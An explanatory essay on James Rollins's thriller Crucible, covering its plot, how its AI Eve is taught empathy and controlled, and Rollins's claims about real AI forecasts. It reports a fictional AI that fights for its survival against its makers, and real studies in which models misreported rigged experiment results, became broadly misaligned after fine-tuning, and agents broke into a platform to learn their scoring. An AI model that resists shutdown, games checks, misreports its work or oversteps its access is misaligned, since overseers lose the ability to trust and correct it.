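# James Rollins's Novel Crucible and Its Artificial General Intelligence, Eve

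## The novel, its story and the factions that want Eve

*Crucible* is a thriller by the American novelist James Rollins about an artificial intelligence, Eve, and the people who steal, kidnap and kill to get it. William Morrow published the novel on 22 January 2019 as the fourteenth in Rollins's Sigma Force series. Sigma Force is a fictional team that works for DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. On his web page for the book, Rollins describes its members as special forces soldiers who were thrown out of the service, then secretly recruited by DARPA and retrained in various sciences. He calls them "scientists with guns".

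Rollins places his own commentary before and after the story. According to the table of contents in Perlego's e-book listing, *Crucible*, the book opens with "Notes from the Historical Record", on witch hunts, and "Notes from the Scientific Record", on AI. A prologue and six parts follow, then an author's note headed "Truth or Fiction". The scientific notes end with a warning that the story contains a hidden curse and that anyone who reads on does so at their own risk. The story shifts between several characters' points of view. *Up Close*, Brown's interview with Rollins for the magazine The Big Thrill, lists a woman in a coma and Eve itself among them, so the reader follows part of the AI's development from its own point of view.

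Mara Silviera, the young computer scientist who builds Eve, had earlier made a translation app that outdid every other on the market. The app is narrow AI, a system competent at a limited range of tasks. Eve is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Rollins also expects an AGI to be self-aware, which most definitions do not require. By the climax, Eve is a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human.

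### From Coimbra to Paris

The prologue is set in June 1611 in the Basque village of Zugarramurdi, where an inquisitor who doubts the charges of witchcraft accepts a relic, a mechanical finger, from a condemned priest. The Crucibulum, a secret sect within the Spanish Inquisition, is about to burn the priest. The sect is still active four centuries later.

*Der Flammenwall* (Rollins, 2021), the German edition, opens the modern story on the night of 21 December in a former prison beneath the old library of the University of Coimbra in Portugal. Five women in their fifties have come to watch a demonstration. One of them, Charlotte Carson, is the US ambassador; the others are the library's director and scientists from Cologne, Tokyo and São Paulo. Six years earlier they founded Bruxas International, a foundation named after the Portuguese word for witches, to support younger women in science.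 Mara, now twenty-two, has held a Bruxas scholarship since she was sixteen. She appears on a screen from a laboratory elsewhere on campus that runs one of the continent's most powerful supercomputers. She tells the women that Xénese, the system she is starting up for them, should be online in a minute.

Nine robed men walk in before the minute is up. Their leader carries a copy of the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a fifteenth-century manual for witch hunters, and calls Xénese an abomination that must not exist. Carson wonders how he knows about it. She clicks Mara's picture off the screen, which hides Mara from the attackers but leaves the camera and microphone running. When the men pour kerosene over the floor, the women decide they would rather be shot than burned, and they charge. The men shoot them down and set the room alight. Publishers Weekly's *Crucible* (2018) lists all five founders among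 the dead.

Meanwhile, the Bruxas emblem on the monitor, a pentagram in a circle, spins faster and faster and starts to break apart. In the end, only the Greek letter sigma remains, according to Bookreporter's *Crucible*.

Mara sees the attack over the video link and flees with a copy of Eve. The Crucibulum steals another, so there are two Eves from this point on. Brown dates the theft to the attack on the demonstration, but the opening chapter does not show it, and Mara's equipment is in a different building while the library cellar burns. It is therefore unclear exactly when and how the sect gets its copy.

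Mara comes from a village in Galicia, in northern Spain, though reviewers often call her Portuguese because she works at Coimbra. Her origin matters because of the prologue, where the priest at the stake shouts that a witch will come who will carry on the legacy of Saint Columba, break the crucible and cleanse the world. In the novel, Columba was a Galician witch.

The second plot begins in Silver Spring, Maryland, on Christmas Eve, three days after the attack. Commander Gray Pierce of Sigma Force and his colleague Monk Kokkalis come back from a bar to find Gray's house wrecked. Monk's wife Kat, also a member of Sigma, lies unconscious on the kitchen floor. Gray's partner Seichan, a former assassin who is eight months pregnant, is missing, and so are Monk's daughters Penny and Harriet, who are six and five.

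The kidnappers are a separate party from the killers in Coimbra. Bookreporter describes them as a Russian group under a woman called Valya, and Publishers Weekly's *The Seventh Plague* shows that a Russian assassin of that name, Valya Mikhailov, had already fought Seichan in an earlier Sigma novel. Brown instead blames the Guild, Sigma's old criminal counterpart, which has risen again. These are most likely two names for the same enemy, and the difference doesn't affect the plot. According to Better Reading's *Thrills, Spills and History*, the kidnappers know that Sigma is connected with the development of the AI, and they take hostages to get it. The connection, according to a Goodreads reader named Skip, is that DARPA, which runs Sigma, had paid for part of Mara's work.

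Valya gives Gray and Monk twenty-two hours to lead her to Mara and Eve, and threatens to torture and kill the girls if they fail. The two men fly to Europe. Kat is the only witness to the abduction, but she cannot speak or move. Monk agrees to an experimental procedure that may let doctors ask her a few questions but may also kill her. Mogsy (2019), in *Book Review*, places this part of the story in a brain-imaging suite at Princeton, where two of Sigma's people work beside the neurologists. Meanwhile, Seichan tries to keep the children alive in captivity and get them out.

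The Crucibulum uses its stolen copy of Eve to attack Paris and a nuclear plant outside the city. The sect works from a base underneath Montparnasse Cemetery, where Kirkus Reviews (2018) describes priestly robes and "whiz-kid hackers" in the same room. According to New Books in Science Fiction's *James Rollins, "Crucible" (William Morrow, 2019)* (2019), Sigma's only hope of preventing the disaster is to release the second Eve, the first one's equal, against it. The two Eves now behave differently because they have had different upbringings. The sect's Eve will do anything to survive, including destroying its makers, while Mara's sides with Sigma. The human enemies meet for the last time in an old fortress in the Pyrenees.

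### The ending

Professional reviewers mostly avoid revealing the ending, so the fullest accounts of it come from ordinary readers, several of whom disliked it. On Goodreads, a reader named Robert complains that at least three main characters should be dead and live only because "computer fixed it". Others make the same complaint about Kat, who nearly dies before Rollins brings her back. This fits Brown's account, which describes Kat's fight for life at the very end as one of the most touching parts of the book. Brown also mentions an alliance that Eve forces on Monk through his prosthetic hand, a DARPA device wired to his brain. In the first Sigma scene, Monk uses the hand to win drinks by calling coin tosses. Robert also complains that one of the heroes kills an unarmed prisoner in revenge and that Rollins passes over the killing.

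Rollins adds quantum physics and time travel late in the novel, which Mogsy thought was "a bit much". richardrbecker, in *A review by richardrbecker*, objected that Rollins ties up some threads very neatly and uses the time travel to leave others wide open. Neither reviewer explains how the time travel works or who travels. In the interview with Brown, Rollins hinted that people may be "joining Eve on her journey" sooner than the last pages suggest. This implies that at least one Eve outlasts the story and goes somewhere humans cannot yet follow.

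There is also a second ending. Rollins (2019), in *Crucible*, his newsletter for the month of publication, announced that the retailer Costco would sell an edition with an alternate ending as a bonus. He quoted his editor's verdict on it, "scary as hell", and gave away none of the plot. The Barnes & Noble edition carried an essay by Rollins, "How to Build a Better Robot", instead. Abroad, the French publisher dropped the witch-hunting title altogether and called the book *E.V.E.*

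### What each side wants, holds and will do

According to Better Reading, the Crucibulum plans to return humanity to the Dark Ages by attacking electrical and telecommunications systems everywhere, beginning with Paris. richardrbecker reasonably asks whether a few electromagnetic-pulse weapons might be easier to obtain than Eve. Using Eve is even odder given the sect's doctrine. Its leader condemns Xénese as born of witchcraft and has its sponsors shot, yet the sect uses a stolen copy of Eve as its main weapon. The sect also has skilled hackers and is willing to destroy a city, but it is not fully united, since one member cares more about money than about ending electricity.

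When the story starts, Valya's group has no copy of Eve and doesn't know where to find one. It uses three hostages to try to make Sigma Force search for Eve, which is easier than hunting for Mara across Europe and gives the group the use of Sigma's skills. The group is willing to hurt small children to get the AI. Its plans for Eve are less clear than the Crucibulum's, and richardrbecker mentions only a different sinister agenda.

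Sigma Force also starts without Eve, and its two aims conflict. Gray and Monk must hand over Eve to get their families back, but as officers they have to keep it from anyone who would use it as a weapon, including Valya. Rollins told Brown that he built the book around this "juggling act" because he thinks a global threat grips readers more when it is also personal. Sigma finally takes what is arguably the heroes' most drastic step by releasing a second superintelligence, a decision it cannot reverse if Mara has misjudged her creation.

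Only Mara and the women of Bruxas wanted Eve for its own sake. The founders saw the demonstration as a proof of concept and as the best result so far of their effort to give women an equal chance in research. Their deaths leave Mara as the only person who has a copy of Eve and understands how it learns. According to Mogsy, Mara wanted to create an AI that would grow with empathy, presumably so that it would not turn on humanity if it ever broke free. At first she trusts nobody and hides. Later she joins Sigma and, according to Skip on Goodreads, speeds up Eve's education so that it can make good decisions in time. Another Goodreads reader, Marialyce, mentions other allies, modern "witches" who seem to have the Church's approval and who help track down the sect.

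### A race to possess Eve

The factions are fighting over a system that already exists. Mara starts Eve up in the first modern chapter, and nobody else in the story is trying to build a rival. The Crucibulum's hackers need to control Eve rather than invent it, and Valya needs to find out where it is. The publisher's summary on *E.V.E*, the author's page for the French edition, also presents the AI as the thing everyone wants.

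When Rollins talks about the real world, he describes a commercial race. Most AI companies, he told Brown, are "rushing to be the first to cross the AGI goal post", while a smaller group works cautiously on AI that is friendly to people. In such a race, the leader may skip safety work for fear of coming second. No laboratory in *Crucible* faces that pressure. Mara has no competitor to beat on 21 December, and the haste comes afterwards, from a massacre, a ransom deadline and an attack already under way.

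Unlike the stolen bomb in the usual thriller, Eve is software, so stealing it does not take it away from Mara. Both sides can have a copy at once, and recovering one would not affect the other, so having a copy never settles the conflict in the way the thieves expect. The Crucibulum gives orders to its copy of Eve, but that copy is still, in the words of New Books in Science Fiction, "a super-intelligence run amok".

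Eve needs no further breakthrough, but it keeps learning throughout the story. Mara is still teaching her copy of Eve while the sect puts the other to work, and her limited time restricts how much it can learn before she has to let it go.

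## How Eve becomes intelligent, learns values and is controlled

Eve starts out with no feeling for anyone. Rollins told Military Press he wanted it to begin with "a cold and calculating intelligence" and to mature as it trained in different kinds of environment. It grows in three stages. At first it is a narrow AI, like Siri or self-driving car software. Rollins calls this "just a rudimentary form of AI" in St. Louis Public Radio's *New thriller by St. Louis native James Rollins probes unsettling aspects* (2019). It then becomes an AGI, and finally an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

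Eve becomes intelligent, learns values and is controlled mostly through schooling. Mara places Eve in one environment after another, and she speeds up the lessons once the killers are after her, so Eve grows up somewhat like a child. Theorists who worry about superintelligence usually imagine an AI that improves its own design. Rollins comes closer to that idea when he writes about the real world than when he describes Eve.

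Rollins told Brown, in *Rollins Spins a Cautionary Tale of Artificial Intelligence*, that he reread *Flowers for Algernon*, Daniel Keyes's 1959 science fiction story, to write Eve's own chapters. In the story, surgery turns Charlie, a man with an intellectual disability, into a genius, until the effect wears off. Keyes tells it through Charlie's own reports, whose spelling and vocabulary show how his mind changes. Rollins develops Eve's language in the same way. Blaine, a reader on Goodreads, quoted a passage in which Eve thinks back to an earlier lesson and concludes that "Change is ///good." The slashes presumably mark a word that Eve has matched to an idea.

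The method has a limit, though, because nobody can write the thoughts of a mind far beyond any human one. Charlie at his cleverest is still human, and an educated reader can keep up with him. Rollins told Military Press that he put mathematics on one of the pages to show Eve passing out of human reach. Readers can tell from it that they no longer follow her, but they can't tell what she is thinking.

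### Weeks, days or hours

The last stage is the fastest. In the questions and answers on his website, James Rollins says the first human-like AI would become a superintelligence in "weeks, days, maybe even hours", and he makes the same claim in the notes that open the novel. This hypothesis is called an intelligence explosion. AI research is intellectual work, so an AI that did it as well as its makers could design a better AI, which could then design an even better one, with each round taking less time than the last. Rollins explains this only by saying that such an intelligence "will not be idle". But an AI that was never idle would still need good ideas, experiments to tell them from bad ones, and chips to run those experiments.

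*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether current models can do this work alone. The research group Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of improving a language model after its main training. Each had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip). Epoch compared the results with a recent human-invented technique that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

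Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and at equal running times the figure fell to 15%. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until a useless method looked better by chance. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, still fell short of it, so the difficulty was in carrying out an idea as well as in having one.

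The 3,000 GPU-hour budget may matter as much as the scores for Rollins's timetable. A single chip would need 125 days to use it up. Mara flees from a supercomputer with Eve, which is inside Mara's own computer, according to the Goodreads reader Marialyce. To improve in hours on such a machine, Eve would have to learn with almost no trial and error.

AI may still speed up AI research despite Epoch's result, because an assistant that cannot invent a method may save the people who do a great deal of time. METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and AI assistance tentatively accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times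 the previous one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Simple arithmetic shows how compounding could do that. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If the pace doubles again after each year's worth, the second takes three months, the third six and a half weeks, the fifth eleven days and the ninth seventeen hours. The total time never exceeds a year, however many follow.

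This calculation does reach weeks, days and hours, but only after more than eleven months of acceleration that people could have noticed. The repeated doubling is also not guaranteed, because chips and experiments may hold it back. Rollins's figures are defensible for the end of an intelligence explosion, but they go well beyond this evidence as a forecast of what happens as soon as one human-level machine starts running.

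### A puppy, a hormone program and a war game

However quickly Eve becomes intelligent, Mara has to give it decent values before it surpasses her. Rollins wants her to build a "friendly AI". The term usually means an AI whose goals include human welfare, but he uses it for one with empathy for people. Empathy can mean understanding what somebody feels, or caring about it, so that their pain changes what one wants to do. A skilled swindler can do the first without the second.

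Eve is supposed to learn empathy mainly by looking after a virtual beagle puppy called Adam, which Mara gives her. Rollins, a former veterinarian, told Brown that he chose a dog to make Eve's training more personal. Pamela Kramer's *‘Crucible’ by James Rollins is a rollercoaster ride of thrills* quotes a sentence from the novel in which the dog has "strengthened her understanding of compassion and empathy" and taught her loyalty and even unconditional love.

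"Understanding" a dog is a weaker achievement than caring about it. Eve could learn to predict a dog's moods, and later a person's, by watching how Adam reacts to attention or neglect. A superintelligence would probably learn that much without a puppy, because people are easier to deal with if it can predict them. Adam would make Eve care only if Eve came to want the dog's welfare for its own sake. Whether that happens depends on what the training rewards. If Eve earns Mara's approval for keeping Adam happy, it may come to value either Adam's happiness or the approval, and its behavior would look the same in both cases while Mara is watching.

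Rollins also told Brown that scientists he consulted had suggested algorithms that imitate the hormones behind human emotion. He called them "mirror programs" and thought they might give an AI some emotion. He did not say whether Mara uses them on Eve.

Hormones change what a person wants in many situations at once. Adrenaline makes escape or attack urgent, and oxytocin helps bind parents to their children. A program could copy this with an internal quantity that rises when a companion is hurt and makes helping count for more than other aims. Unlike lessons in reading moods, this acts directly on motives, so it could produce something like caring, but it could just as well produce fear or rage. People have all these hormones and still hold witch trials, and the attachment that makes them protect their own can also make them brutal to outsiders.

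The last method comes from an experiment that researchers described to Rollins. Before an AI played a war game, the researchers gave it a simulated player as a partner and made protecting that partner its goal. Rollins concluded, generously, "That way, it learned to empathize with the fictional player." The AI had to predict where danger to its partner would come from, so it learned some understanding, at least of the game. Its goal also concerned somebody else's welfare, which is closer to caring than anything in the quoted sentence about Adam. But the researchers supplied that goal and confined it to one partner, and protecting a partner in a war game presumably means fighting everybody on the other side. A better test would be to stop rewarding protection, or to give the AI a stranger to look after.

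In the 1966 novel *Flowers for Algernon*, the longer version of Keyes's story, Charlie learns to see through people faster than he learns to love them, and he comes to believe that intelligence without affection leads to breakdown. Rollins needs the same moral in *Crucible*, because Eve could easily develop as Charlie did.

### Two copies, two upbringings

After the theft, two copies of Eve are raised differently, somewhat like twins in a twin study. Rollins told Military Press that he split Eve "between dark and light": the copy in Mara's care nurtures and protects humans, while the stolen copy "mirrors the torture done to her". Blaine found it "surprisingly effective" that Rollins sets the worry about an ethical AI beside Gray's and Seichan's fears of becoming parents. Both plots are about how much upbringing can determine what a child or an AI becomes.

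Comparing the two Eves is a flawed experiment because Mara goes on teaching her copy after the theft, so the sect's Eve has both been tortured and missed those lessons. If the sect's Eve had already learned compassion from Adam, then cruelty undid Mara's work, and her method is fragile. If it had not, the sect may have received a cold and calculating machine and made it worse. Either reading is possible because it is unclear when the sect obtained its copy.

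Real experiments give some support to the idea that a narrow experience can change an AI's behavior broadly, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers.

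In a comparison run, the team kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security lesson. The broad misconduct did not appear, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The misconduct seems to have depended on the code coming from the kind of assistant that would insert a security flaw without telling the user. This makes it more believable that an Eve that learned to do one sort of harm would become generally harmful.

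The experiment does not support Rollins's explanation, however. GPT-4o learned from examples of an assistant harming other people, whereas the stolen Eve turns cruel because others are cruel to it. The closest match in the novel is the order to attack Paris, which trains Eve to do harm, rather than the torture. The results were also inconsistent. Four in five answers were still acceptable, and the model showed no lasting plan or will to survive, both of which the sect's Eve has. Nor did the experiment test the reverse case, Mara's assumption that kindness to one puppy will extend to eight billion people.

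### Keeping hold of Eve

Mara's first protection is secrecy, but it has failed before the story properly begins because the leader of the killers already knows about Xénese. In his opening notes, Rollins argues that secrecy also makes bans on self-aware AI useless, since companies and organisations can evade them by working in remote places. They could evade any rule meant to make AI safer in the same way. Possessing Eve doesn't guarantee control either, because there are two Eves.

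The Crucibulum tries to control its copy of Eve by force, tormenting it and ordering it to destroy Paris. Threats work only on something that cares what happens to it, and Eve cares very much. According to Mogsy, the novel's main idea is that a self-aware AI would soon start protecting itself from human intervention. An AI with almost any aim has a reason to stay switched on, even if it feels no fear, because it cannot pursue that aim once somebody has deleted it. A threat of deletion therefore gives the captive Eve a reason to obey now and a reason to get rid of its captors later, and the second reason outweighs the first as Eve grows stronger. Brown begins her article with the line "You are my creator, but I am your master," which Frankenstein's monster says to Victor.

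A future AI could even coerce the reader in the present. Blaine mentions that the novel discusses Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help create it. Only people who have heard the idea are at risk. This is very probably the curse in Rollins's opening warning, since he says on his website that the danger lies in knowledge the book contains. The usual reply is that once such an AI existed, it would gain nothing by punishing anyone.

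Rollins's answer to all this is a friendly AI as strong as the hostile one. He told Brown that no human can fight at the level of a dangerous superintelligence, so people will need "a soldier who can fight on our side", one that also has empathy, sympathy and some relationship to the human condition. He called this defender a "friendly gatekeeper". The core of his argument is sound, because even if Mara knew exactly how to make an AI care about people, that would not stop a sect that did not want to use her method.

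But the abilities that would let the second Eve stop the first would also let it do what the first is doing. Before releasing it, Mara and Sigma need to know that it cares about people and does not merely understand what they hope to see. Their only evidence is its behaviour in training, where an Eve that pretended to care could act just like one that did. They cannot rely on its own account either. In Epoch's test, the models' reports overstated their successes, and human researchers had to check the work to find out. Sigma can reasonably take the risk during the attack on Paris, because the alternative is a disaster already under way. A government with years to prepare would have much less justification for adding a second superintelligence to the first.

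Rollins's timetable makes the plan even harder. If an AI can go from human level to superintelligence in hours, a defender that starts a day late may never catch up. In the novel the two sides are evenly matched because they have copies of the same program, but rival AIs from separate laboratories might not be.

A copy of Eve also takes over Monk's prosthetic hand in a forced alliance. Brown does not say which copy, but an alliance suggests the friendly one. If so, the copy that defends humanity takes control of part of a man's body without his consent. It may have good reasons, but a benevolent AI that overrides people whenever it has good reasons is still not under their control.

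Real AI agents have already escaped their restrictions with much less provocation than the stolen Eve. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, examined an incident in which OpenAI agents worked together for days to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how an evaluation scored them, and the incident involved no torture or threat to their existence.

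### How readers received the AI chapters

Many reviewers thought the AI was the best part of the book. Ray Palen of Bookreporter said that Rollins had never written anything so "frightening and scarily plausible", and richardrbecker, who was lukewarm about the novel as a whole, thought the development of the AI succeeded. Blaine found that plot so absorbing that he did not miss the usual amount of history. The book also seems to have gained force with time. *A review by bookanonjeff* (2023) called the threat "all too real", partly because news coverage by then made AGI seem imminent.

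Most complaints are about the amount of detail on Eve. In *A review by klpurcell*, klpurcell gave the novel four stars out of five but found many of the passages about the two Eves too complex and skimmed or skipped them. James, a Goodreads reader who works in technology, thought the detail turned the story into "an education and guessing game". Chris Wood, also on Goodreads, called the book an essay with a very short story attached and disliked the "bizarre" chapters from Eve's point of view. Another Goodreads reader understood why Eve's language had to develop but thought a couple of examples would have been enough. That seems fair, since the device from Keyes makes its point quickly. These readers are a minority, though, since about four in five of the nearly 12,000 Goodreads ratings are four or five stars.

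The late turn to quantum physics and time travel bothered even readers who liked Eve, including Mogsy and richardrbecker. Brown reports that Rollins expects AI to make time travel possible one day. But Rollins had won these readers over with technology that seemed only a few years away, and time travel requires a different kind of belief. A Goodreads reader named Chris accepted that many of the book's outlandish inventions were plausible or already in development, but thought Rollins had combined them in a way that made them "less authentic than fairies and magical wizards".

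## What Rollins claims about real AI research

Rollins told Military Press that he wrote *Crucible* for "the non-believers", meaning people who doubt that human-like AI is coming. He argues with them mostly outside the story, in the notes at the beginning and end of the book and in promotional interviews.

The opening note, "Notes from the Scientific Record", takes up three pages of the German edition. Rollins begins with the end of humanity, quotes three famous men on a coming crisis, and then reveals that the crisis is the first truly human-like AI. He says AI is already so common that people no longer notice it, and that computers make nearly 70% of Wall Street trades without human involvement, in under three milliseconds. The figure is plausible for automated trading, but much of that trading follows fixed rules that few people would call intelligent. Rollins ends by saying that nobody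 can prevent a superintelligence or predict whether it will be a kindly god or a cold devil. The book's two epigraphs have already introduced both images. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google manager who founded a church devoted to AI, says that people are about to create what is effectively a god, and Elon Musk says that they are summoning a demon.

The closing note, "Truth or Fiction", separates the real science from the invented. Rollins told Brown that 90% of the science in Kat's medical treatment comes from current research. Sahitya, a reader on Goodreads, concluded from the note that almost all the technology in the book is real apart from the AI, and the Apple Books review also mentions an afterword about real innovations. So Rollins seems to claim the most accuracy for the hospital scenes and the least for Eve, although the opening note alone would lead a reader to expect the reverse.

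The essay "How to Build a Better Robot" reached fewer people. AuthorWars, a bibliographic site, lists it as exclusive to the Barnes & Noble edition. In his newsletter, Rollins describes it only as a personal essay tied to the story.

Rollins interviewed about two dozen people who work on AI, whom he does not name in his press interviews. He told The Real Book Spy that he asked them what they were working on at that moment, because the field moves fast and a novel takes a long time to reach the shops. He also read sceptics, but *Our Final Invention* (2013), by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, affected him most. He told Brown it was the most disturbing cautionary non-fiction he had read since *The Hot Zone*, Richard Preston's book about Ebola.

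Barrat traces the intelligence explosion to I. J. Good, a statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the book, Barrat points out that people who quote Good's 1965 paper usually leave out his view that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. They also leave out his condition that the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Rollins combines hope and worry in much the same way, and his friendly AI fills the role of Good's docile machine.

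### Three famous warnings

Rollins's favourite quotation is Stephen Hawking's "worst event in the history of civilization". Hawking said something close to this at the Web Summit in Lisbon on 6 November 2017, but Rollins omits his condition and his uncertainty. The National's *Stephen Hawking* reports that he said AI could be the worst event in the history of our civilisation unless we learn to prepare for the risks and avoid them. In the same speech, he said it might be the biggest event in that history, or the worst, and that "We just don't know."

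Rollins could have used a gloomier Hawking quotation. According to *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All* (Detrick, 2017), Hawking had told Wired a week earlier that he thought AI would eventually replace humans.

The other two warnings come from September 2017. Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. Musk replied on Twitter a few days later that competition between nations for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. Rollins reports the gist of both, but in his note all three men seem to be describing one future event, the arrival of a machine like Eve. Putin was talking about leadership in a whole field of technology. Musk feared a contest between governments, which could start a war even if nobody had built a human-like machine. Hawking was talking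 about "effective AI", which is also broader than a machine like Eve.

### The meeting that gave up on a ban

The note's most surprising claim is that people from IBM, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon met secretly in February 2018 with officials from Europe, Russia, Singapore, Australia and the Arab states. Rollins says they agreed that human existence was at stake and concluded that international rules would not stop anyone from developing a self-aware AI.

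The German text sets this at the "Weltwirtschaftsgipfel", or world economic summit, but Rollins almost certainly has in mind a roundtable at the World Government Summit in Dubai. Either he or his translator probably confused the names. The World Economic Forum in Davos, which the German name suggests, met in January that year, while the World Government Summit ran from 11 to 13 February. TradeArabia's *World Government Summit to host AI forum* (2018) announced that the summit would include a forum on governing AI. Futurism describes a closed-door roundtable on the subject whose organisers included the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates. Managers from IBM Watson, Microsoft and Facebook, three of the four companies Rollins names, attended. Havrda (2019), in *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019*, calls the next February's roundtable in Dubai the second of its kind, so the first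 would have taken place in 2018.

The forum was private rather than secret, since the press had announced it days before. Its purpose also makes Rollins's account of the outcome doubtful. According to Futurism, the organisers wanted to draft guidelines for governing AI that every country could adopt, which is an unlikely aim for people who all thought international rules were useless.

Rollins may have confused the roundtable with a speech that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave on the last day of the summit. TradeArabia's *Future of superintelligence far from clear* (2018) reports that Bostrom said superintelligence could wipe out the human race but that governments could do little to control it yet. He thought it was too early to regulate, which leaves open whether regulation could work later.

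Rollins's argument that secret laboratories could evade a ban is more convincing for a program like Eve, which Mara can carry with her, than for today's most capable models. Companies train those models in data centres that are full of specialised chips and use as much electricity as a town, and the chips and electricity use are hard to hide. The argument would be stronger if better methods let a small group train equally capable models on ordinary machines.

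### A poll of experts

According to the Q&A on James Rollins's website, a recent poll found that 42% of computer experts expected human-like AI within the decade, and half of those expected it within five years. The German translation garbles this by saying that 42% expected it within a decade and "the other half" within five years, although 42% is not half.

Rollins does not say whose poll it was. The number matches a poll that Barrat and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel conducted at AGI-11, a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, in which about 42% of respondents expected AGI before 2030. If this is the source, "within the decade" is roughly right for a book published in 2019, although the respondents were looking nineteen years ahead. But 2030 was the earliest date the poll offered, so the five-year figure cannot come from it. Rollins may have used a different poll or added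 something he heard in his interviews.

The AGI-11 poll would be weak evidence in any case. Only about 60 people answered, all attending a conference about AGI, so 42% is about 25 people. Larger surveys gave later dates. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. The median reply gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, using a higher threshold: machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance of this within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. Even so, an accurate note in 2019 would have told readers that most experts expected such machines to be decades away.

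### AlphaGo Zero

Rollins's main example of rapid progress is AlphaGo Zero, a program made by Google's AI company DeepMind to play the board game Go. He says that it taught itself the game in three days and then beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

The score of 100 to 0 and the three days of training are correct. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, reports both. The loser, though, was the version that had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. An earlier AlphaGo had defeated the European champion Fan Hui the year before. A much stronger version, AlphaGo Master, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. AlphaGo Zero needed a larger network and 40 days of training to beat Master, 89 games to 11.

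The program started with the rules and played random moves at first. For each position, its neural network produced suggested moves and an estimate of who would win. A search used these to look several moves ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. After each game, the programmers' algorithm adjusted the network to match the search and the final result more closely, which improved the next search. The program played nearly five million games this way in three days.

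Go suits this method unusually well because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and quickly, and the winner is always clear. Mara has no such score for compassion, and nobody can simulate five million versions of a human life to see which ends well. The trained program could also only play Go. DeepMind soon used the same method for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but it trained a new network from scratch for each game. Programs of this kind can also have strange weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur repeatedly beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also learned by playing itself, with a simple encircling trick that a decent human player would have noticed.

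AlphaGo Zero was evidence that a machine could very quickly become superhuman at a task with clear rules, but it was much weaker evidence about human-like intelligence. The language models that later made AGI seem close began in nearly the opposite way, by learning from enormous amounts of human writing, though their makers now also train them extensively by trial and error on tasks a computer can check.

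### The forecasts, eight years on

Rollins asked every researcher he interviewed when the breakthrough would come, and he has given three versions of their answers. He had probably finished the interviews by November 2018, when advance reviews of the novel appeared. The table therefore uses 2018 as the starting year for the forecasts he reported, and compares them with two that founders of DeepMind made in late 2026.

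| Forecast | What has to arrive | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 12 years (The Real Book Spy) | "True human-like" AI | 2023–2030 |
| 5 to 10 years (Military Press) | Self-aware, human-like AI | 2023–2028 |
| 5 to 15 years (St. Louis Public Radio) | Self-aware AI at least as intelligent as people | 2023–2033 |
| 65% chance (Shane Legg, November 2026) | "Minimal AGI", able to do the mental tasks that people typically can | Before 2028 |
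| 2 to 3 years (Demis Hassabis, October 2026) | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |

Rollins's accounts differ slightly. He told The Real Book Spy that the answers ranged from five to twelve years, but St. Louis Public Radio gives the average as five to fifteen, and the average could not be fifteen if the highest answer was twelve. He was presumably speaking from memory. No one can check how he chose the researchers, who were far more optimistic than those in the surveys.

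They may still be the better forecasters. The earliest date, 2023, has passed, but the later ones fit what Legg and Hassabis now expect. Digg reported Legg's estimate in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), and The Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's in *'It's Soon'* (2026). Legg had already picked 2028 as a likely date in 2011. Both men run or helped found a company that is trying to build AGI, so they have inside knowledge but also a reason to think the work is going well.

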